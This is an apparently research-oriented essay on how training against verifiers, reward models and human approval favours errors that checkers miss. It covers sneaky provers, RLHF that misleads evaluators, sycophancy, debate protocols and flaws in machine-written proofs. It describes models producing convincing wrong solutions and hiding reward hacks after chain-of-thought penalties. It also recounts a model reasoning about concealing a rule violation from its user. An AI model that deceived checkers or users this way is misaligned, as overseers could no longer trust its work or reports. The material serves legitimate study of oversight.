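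To test this directly with human reviewers, experimenters would have to estimate how often the reviewers miss each kind of error, using both planted errors and the model's own. They would need to do this before training and again afterwards, in case the rates had changed. They would also need a comparison model rewarded for arguments that are actually correct. Without one, they couldn't tell whether slips had become rarer simply because the model had become better at algebra.

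Someone other than the verifier would then have to judge the accepted arguments. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that training records cannot replace this step. A verifier that accepts every correct argument and some wrong ones gives the same verdicts as it would if everything it accepted were correct, so even complete records of rewards and verdicts don't show which is the case.

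The selection argument would gain support if the model's errors shifted more than the comparison model's towards the kinds with the highest miss rates, and away from common errors that reviewers usually catch. It would lose support if the mix of errors changed little, or if it changed in the same way for both models. If the errors shifted towards kinds that reviewers miss in the model's work but not in human work, the argument would still hold, but the historical cases would be a poor guide to where the errors are. If many accepted errors fitted none of the seven kinds, the classification would need more kinds.

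## Models trained to mislead a checker

Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded their models for a verifier's approval, and the padded explanations were a side effect. Other researchers deliberately train a model to mislead a verifier so they can use the model's wrong solutions to improve the verifier.

### The prover-verifier game

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that score high, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong solutions that score high. The two provers are usually one model told which role to play.

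In each round, developers train a verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then train the provers against it. They add the provers' latest solutions to the next verifier's training examples, so it can learn to catch tricks that fooled the previous one. The aim is a helpful prover whose correct solutions are easy to check, a property researchers call legibility.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define success by two conditions:

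- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write.

Soundness means a miss rate of zero for every kind of error. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning that the verifier commits to a way of judging, the provers respond as well as they can, and nobody gains by changing strategy. But the proof assumes provers that could produce any solution to any problem. Real models can't, and training may never reach the equilibrium, so experiments are needed to show whether the game is useful in practice.

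### OpenAI's test on school mathematics

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the prover-verifier game in 2021 and tried it on toy problems. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers. In the main run, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. Each round restarted from the original models, and only the verifier's training examples changed between rounds.

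The sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Sharing a model with the helpful prover might have been holding it back, so the researchers also trained separate attackers, which took longer in later rounds too. After the first round, no attacker managed within 8,000 training steps to beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against an even smaller verifier, two of the three kinds of attack kept working for several more rounds.

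A larger verifier did not always work better. One as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This would fit the finding in *Verification Mirage* that models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. A verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover made training unstable, and the prover wrote nonsense.

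### From obvious mistakes to single slips

Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to be sound except in one place. The appendix prints four wrong solutions that received high scores:

| When the prover wrote it | Problem | What goes wrong | Answer given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, late | Minutes spent on the last of three exams | Three wrong sums, including 45 + 90 = 110 | 33 | 45 |
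| Second round, early | Glasses of lemonade left after selling 60% of 120 | An essay on why people sell lemonade, with hardly any calculation | Unclear | 48 |
| Fourth round, late | Each person's share of the cost of paint | 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 (it is 2.875), rounded up to 4 gallons | $100 | $75 |
| Fourth round, late | Trees needed for a winter's firewood | November has 11 days, 28 − 11 = 14, and 70 ÷ 75 = 16.67 | 17 | 8 |

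The paint solution has a subtle flaw, an error in one division. It adds the areas correctly, rounds up for a sensible reason and splits the bill fairly, so a reader who does not redo that division will find nothing wrong. The firewood solution comes from the same late stage of training, but its mistakes are as crude as any from the first round. Flaws therefore became subtler only on average, and crude mistakes could still fool the small verifier.

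To measure the shift, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of each wrong solution. The average rating rose over the rounds of training, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. So each argument still contained a flaw that a stronger model could detect, even as the rest of it improved.

Kirchner and colleagues did not sort the flaws by type. The four or five printed examples include arithmetic slips and one mistake in turning the words of a problem into an equation, but they are too few to show how common each type was.

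That makes it hard to judge the predictions. Obvious mistakes became less common, which fits the prediction that errors a checker usually catches will become rare. But the researchers changed the verifier every round, which also changed the miss rates, so this is not a clean test. The lemonade essay and the 11-day November fit the prediction that some accepted errors will be ones honest authors almost never make. No human took part in the training, so the results don't show whether the models came to rely on the errors that human reviewers miss.

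### Judges with 45 seconds

In their main study with human judges, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors give 15,983 verdicts on finished solutions from the helpful prover and a comparison model. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

The comparison model was trained only to get the right answer. It became very good at this, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. With the helpful prover, the contractors became more accurate and faster over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although it solved many more problems.

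The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker, because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors who had a minute for each solution. They correctly identified a fairly high proportion of the sneaky solutions, but that proportion fell over the rounds. All ten saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. Practice should have improved their accuracy, hiding some of the increase in difficulty, but fatigue could have caused the whole decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, though they report the decline in their abstract without this warning.

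If the decline is real, wrong solutions selected to fool a small model also become harder for people to judge. Researchers could then learn something about human miss rates from inexpensive experiments with machine verifiers. Even so, a contractor spending 45 seconds on a school problem is doing a very different task from a referee spending ten hours on a research paper.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

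The helpful prover solved roughly 60% of the problems, compared with roughly 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Because of it, a developer may prefer the more accurate model even though its work is harder to check.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game only 22.3%.

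The set-up probably accounts for part of that gap. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and they note that their ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its solution, which could have been another main cause of its low score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Dividing the work also creates a new risk, because when the solver is wrong, which happened 43% of the time, a faithful translator has to write a tidy argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in the theoretical version of their game, the faithful translator then has the same job as the sneaky one. In the experiments, they penalized the faithful translator for very convincing write-ups of wrong answers, but they penalized unconvincing ones more heavily. A clear translation is therefore evidence that the solver was right only if the verifier can be trusted to reject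 clear translations of wrong answers.

### A prover that was only told to deceive

Instructing a finished model to defend a wrong answer takes much less work than training one to do so. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) did this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, using 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. The prover, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, knew the correct option but had to argue for another. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge the argument for up to 12 rounds and was not warned that the prover might be dishonest.

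The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of the 198 runs, or 6.1%. In a second set of runs, the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, and the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

The same verifier did worse against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, its first answer was wrong 47 times, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers (14.9%) unchanged. This must be partly because honest mistakes happen on hard questions, where the verifier also knows less, while the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers on easy questions too. The verifier was also strict overall, accepting only 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged.

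On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25.0% of its correct ones, so its acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was right. Nobody ran the deceptive prover on these questions, but it would probably have succeeded often, since Haiku already accepted nearly a third of ordinary mistakes.

These results don't test the predictions about training. The deceptive prover never received thousands of verdicts, so its arguments had not been selected for the flaws that Haiku misses. The 6.1% and 9.1% show only what one model could do on request. A trained prover could plausibly do much better, because in the OpenAI experiment training continued until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as correct ones.

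### Rewarding approval alone

In ordinary training, nobody instructs a model to be wrong. To imitate this, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They let each round run until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. With small verifiers, the prover repeatedly fell that low on school problems it had at first solved fairly well.

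The formula for the effect of training does not predict such a collapse as applied earlier, because we assumed that the verifier always accepts correct arguments, so no error could earn more than a correct argument. Real verifiers sometimes rate a wrong solution above a correct one. Suppose a verifier accepts correct solutions 90% of the time but accepts one rare kind of error 99% of the time. At a temperature of 0.01, training multiplies the weight of that error, relative to correct solutions, by exp(0.09/0.01), or about 8,100. An error that appeared in one solution in 1,000 before training would appear in 89% of them afterward. So training can make a model worse even at problems it could already solve, if the verifier accepts some error slightly more often than it accepts correct solutions.

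A newer experiment found a milder version of this with harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. The decline was faster with a still weaker judge.

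Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model wrote both the solutions and the criticisms, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. With this form of debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

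The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections.

This supports the claim that training for approval finds a judge's weak points, on either side of an argument. It is also the closest of these experiments to the predictions, because the solver was not instructed to deceive. But Kenton and colleagues measured the overall rate of accepted errors, which does not show whether the mix of errors shifted towards the kinds the judge was most likely to miss at the start.

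### Arguments whose wrong step nobody can find

A critic can help a judge only if the critic can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims. The debate then moved to a disputed claim, and this repeated until the claim was simple enough to judge.

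The researchers found ways to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but not with what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments whose conclusion both debaters know is false, so both know that the argument is wrong, but neither can say which step is at fault. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds like a weak objection.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Tests for prime numbers are a simple example. If n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves remainder 4. So 15 is not prime, and the calculation proves this without revealing the factors 3 and 5. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of such numbers.

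Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number of this sort has no prime factors below some value X and none above it, and therefore has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false. But if she could always tell which one, she could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

A judge might see through this example, since hunting for factors is obviously harder than running a quick test. Barnes and Christiano say the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, with about 30 claims before even half of the argument had been laid out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim. If an argument needs 60 claims and a judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 55% sure of the conclusion.

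Checking a few steps at random does not help much either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference timetable that has to meet 100 requirements. If the timetable breaks one of them, and a reviewer carries out each randomly chosen check correctly 90% of the time, the reviewer needs more than 300 checks that find no problem to reduce the chance of accepting the bad timetable to 5%.

The physics evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The researchers acknowledged in the discussion under their post that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Someone new to the arguments might have been better at finding them than the debaters were.

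The history of mathematics includes flawed arguments that were hard to fault even though nobody designed them to be. For example, Voevodsky and Kapranov published a theorem in good faith, and it had a known counterexample long before anyone found the mistake in the proof.

Obfuscation hides a wrong step among many sound ones. The wrong step could be any of the seven kinds of error in the classification, so obfuscation is not an eighth kind. The predictions assume a single miss rate for each kind of error, but an omitted case is harder to find in a 200-page proof than in a two-page one. A model trained against a checker with limited time could therefore learn to write longer arguments without changing the kinds of error in them.

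### Debate with an estimator

One response is to design a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it again. After several levels, a person judges a small claim directly. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the size of that error; otherwise it loses in the same proportion.

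Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims and knows that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a 10% chance of being wrong and losing 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it cannot benefit from a flaw that it cannot find itself.

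Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computation than the prover uses. The bound on the estimator's computation grows by a factor of roughly eight for each extra subclaim at each level, so an argument must split into only a few subclaims at a time.

An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if the following holds whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε:

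P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means the conclusion depends less on any one subclaim. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, because if each step has a 1% chance of being the only wrong one, the proof has a 10% chance of failing.

The difference grows with the number of levels. Developers need about ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal from an argument with d levels. For three levels, this is 64 debates if each level is as stable as the drug example, but 1,000 if each level consists of ten necessary steps. The argument then also has 1,000 steps at the bottom, so the game is no better than picking steps at random.

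Ordinary proofs are therefore the worst case for this method. It can reject a true claim because the argument is unstable, since it cannot distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a wrong one, but instability alone does not make it accept a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and keep the estimator for questions of evidence. That seems sensible, although someone would still have to check that each Lean statement matches the intended subclaim.

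The guarantee also applies to ideal play, which training may not reach. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play the game on long reading tasks and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

The version of the theory that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras released in June 2025 had an error in its main theorem, because they defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given others instead of its probability alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. As in theHigherGeometer's paper, the error was in a definition that later results depended on.

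## Models trained on human approval

OpenAI's experiment rewarded the sneaky prover for wrong solutions. In a more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then rewards the first model for outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process could produce misleading arguments even though nobody asks for them.

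### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such arguments in two tasks, using small models with about seven billion parameters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

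The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

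| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy in the reading task fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

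The last column is the miss rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing on different questions. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so the rise isn't due to them giving up either. Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise.

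### What the accepted wrong answers looked like

Wen and colleagues describe the accepted answers without using the seven kinds of error in this classification, but most of their descriptions fit one.

Invented evidence is an unsupported lemma. In an argument about open-access publishing, the model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In other arguments, the model selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, which is closer to faulty reporting. A subtle causal fallacy, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first, usually contains a hidden assumption.

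Most of the faulty programs seem to leave out a possible case. For example, a hypothetical program that finds the largest number in a list might start with 0 and replace it whenever it meets a larger number. It works on every list that contains a positive number but fails when all the numbers are negative. In one real case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

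Some errors became rarer after training. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and the trained model did this less often. The trained model also wrote less code that would crash on extreme inputs, a problem evaluators often looked for first. Both changes fit the prediction that training removes the errors a checker usually catches.

The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions. Tangled code makes every kind of error harder to find, as length does in a proof. The evaluators couldn't easily follow the code, so they had to rely on their tests.

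### The missing stories

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran its code because they wanted to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't identify the right answer, and the model being trained usually had too little of the story to find it. Training could therefore improve little except how plausible the argument sounded.

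Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore also have made some difference, although they attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text.

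The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers easier or harder to spot than the original model's.

The programming result is less in doubt, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

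In a reply included in the same post, the original researchers say that popular training software often truncates text, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The first point is a weak defence, because a careful developer would try to avoid truncation. The second is stronger, because a reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as a referee who never opens the cited paper.

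Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice, but their reading-comprehension result supports the narrower claim that training on approval favors persuasive arguments when the judge cannot check the answer and the model usually cannot work it out.

### Evidence from other models

The critics accept that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

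Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, had a model write 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

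These scores predicted the effect of stronger selection. The researchers had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model had scored agreement higher than disagreement, and less often on the others.

Their mathematics uses the same exponential weighting as the selection formula, so the result again depends on the model's starting habits. If training doubles the weight of responses that agree with the mistake, relative to those that correct it, an initial share of 20% grows to 33%, but an initial share of 1% grows only to 2%. A model that already answers correctly whatever the user suggests has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

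If a model agreed with a user's mistake in a proof, it would be relying on an unsupported lemma that the user supplied. This kind of error is hard for the user to catch because they already believe the lemma.

### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer could try to find misleading answers by reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this might work because developers reward the final answer but usually not the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. In a test in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, one model checked another's work on coding tasks for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut without doing the task properly. The monitoring model did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning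 than when it saw only actions and outputs.

Google found out by accident what happens when training does not leave the reasoning alone. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report:

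- The model used terms related to hacking 61% less often.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure means that there were 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

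In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may differ in other runs.

The selection argument explains the result without supposing that the model decided to hide anything. Once reasoning affects the reward, it becomes another text that a checker judges, and training favors shortcuts that the model does not mention. An admission in the reasoning is therefore still useful evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of one is weak evidence of honest work, especially after training has penalized admissions. (Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.)

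### Intent, selection or fluent error

A wrong program that passes all of an evaluator's tests could have come about in several ways. The model may have known that the program was wrong and expected the tests to miss the fault (intent). Training may have favored such programs because they passed, whether or not the model could tell that they were wrong (selection). Or the model may have failed at a hard problem and written the same program it would have written without training on approval (fluent error), in which case the program would not be a deceptive argument in the sense used here.

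Researchers can test for fluent error by training a copy of the model on true correctness instead of human approval. If the copy's wrong answers are just as convincing as the original's, approval training does not explain why the original's are convincing. Wen and colleagues' comparison is evidence that fluent error is not the whole explanation, though many of the answers on the reading task must have started as guesses about text the model never saw.

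Another test compares what a model claims with what it believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used small Llama models as shopping assistants and varied the product information they received. When this information showed that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, one model still claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training for user satisfaction and 67.9% after. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

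The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Its beliefs had changed much less than its claims, which is strong evidence against fluent error. The training seems to have made the model less committed to reporting the truth without making it much more confused.

It is harder to tell intent from selection by comparing a model's claims with its beliefs. Liang and colleagues measure indifference to truth as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. A model that always claims what it believes has r near 1, one that always claims the opposite has r near −1, and one whose claims don't depend on its beliefs has r near 0. But a dishonest seller says a product has a feature whether or not he believes it does. His claims hardly depend on his beliefs, so he would score as indifferent even though he lies deliberately.

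A general habit of overclaiming may also exist in newer models. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, connects cheating on coding tasks with overconfident answers about a software tool that does not exist. It suggests that a general tendency to bullshit could explain both, but so could something else, such as the developer's priorities.

The best evidence of intent is often the model's own reasoning. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which the model recognized a rule and a way to comply with it, broke the rule anyway, and reasoned about concealing this from the user. That is much harder to explain as a well-worded mistake. But one such case is only suggestive, because models can learn to write reasoning that doesn't determine what they do. Google's episode shows why finding no such cases is also weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive.

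Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3% at recognizing faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Guessing would score 50%. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. Perhaps that model had no internal signal of deception, or perhaps the probe measured the wrong signal.

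A more direct experiment would change what the model is told about the checker. Suppose the checker used in training never tested negative numbers, and the model is then told that a new checker will test them but will skip very long lists. If the model now makes its errors on long lists instead, it is probably taking the checker into account. If it still makes them on negative numbers, selection during training is the simpler explanation. The result would be less conclusive for a model trained against many checkers, because it could have learned to respond to descriptions of checkers by habit.

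Someone checking a single argument usually doesn't need to know why the model made an error. Testing a faulty program on a list of negative numbers exposes the bug whatever its cause, and an invented statistic is missing from the source whether the model lied or guessed. The cause matters more to the developer, who has to prevent the next error. Full stories helped when the model was guessing, and a reward that tests negative numbers would stop training from favoring programs that fail on them. If the model looks for whatever the checker skips, the developer would also have to keep it from learning which checks are coming.

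## Errors in the machine-written proofs of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics research papers written by models much stronger than those in the approval experiments, which did not write research mathematics. Mathematicians then began to check the papers.

These papers can't test the selection argument properly, because we don't know which verifier OpenAI used in training or how often it missed each kind of error. But we can still ask whether experts find the same kinds of error in machine-written proofs as in human ones.

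### The October release

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October cover 372 problems, and some of the manuscripts rely on others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Even if all of those are full solutions, a third of the full solutions have no Lean proof.

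OpenAI itself warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and nearby fields.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes, which mathematicians study as a test of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems with a Clay prize.

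A wrong sign is a mistake people often make in long calculations, but this one spread unusually fast. In Bergman's reviews, two papers had wrong results because they relied on another flawed paper, but that paper had already been published and could be read first. Here the flawed manuscript and the two that depended on it appeared on the same day, before any outside expert had checked the first.

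Other results in the release have the same structure. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the release. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right would be about 86%.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation, but does not give a number for each kind. The corrected statements and clearer assumptions seem to fix errors like the dropped hypotheses that Axiom found in the classification of finite simple groups. Leech and colleagues consider this amount of repair normal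 for new mathematics.

The withdrawals and revisions affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts yet. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton wrote that the write-ups seemed to vary wildly in quality and that checking them all would take months.

The errors found first are also likely to be the easiest kinds to find. Lebesgue's mistake about projections lasted 11 years, and Roby's misquoted formula lasted 59. If the October manuscripts contain errors like those, we probably don't know about them yet.

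### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. But a reader of a paper with a Lean proof still has to check whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning of the original problem, and whether the written proof is also correct.

Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release match the original problems. Checking this should be quick for some results. One of the strongest is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this October result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's main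 library, so there is little room for a mismatch.

Checking statements is harder when a project has to write many new definitions and lemmas. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the machine formalization of a long proof about quantum computing and lists defects that reviewers caught in drafts. One draft lemma included a premise that was not in the formalization plan. The proof never used the premise, so Lean reported no error, but the lemma would have applied to fewer cases than intended. Elsewhere, the written plan, already marked complete, gave a coefficient ten times too small. A reader who trusted the plan would have thought the project had proved more than it had.

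The written proof and the Lean proof can differ even when their main theorems match. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to another of the Clay problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes OpenAI's account that its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

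Bastounis and colleagues found that parts of the written proof and the Lean proof do not match. One difference is in a lemma about solving the equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). To bound the first m derivatives of the solution φ, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more about F.

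We can see why four extra derivatives are enough by breaking F into waves and counting powers of the frequency k:

1. Recovering φ from F multiplies each wave by at most about |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ.
3. Because F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave in F is no larger than a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.

Together these leave |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, roughly r waves have a frequency near r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The written lemma therefore seems right, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

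The second difference is in how the proofs bound a term that involves the fluid's pressure. The written proof cites a theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof splits the term differently, without using that theorem, and gets a different bound. The theorem is standard, so there is no reason to think the citation is wrong. But if the written proof had misquoted its source, as Roby did, the Lean proof would not have exposed the mistake, because it doesn't use the theorem.

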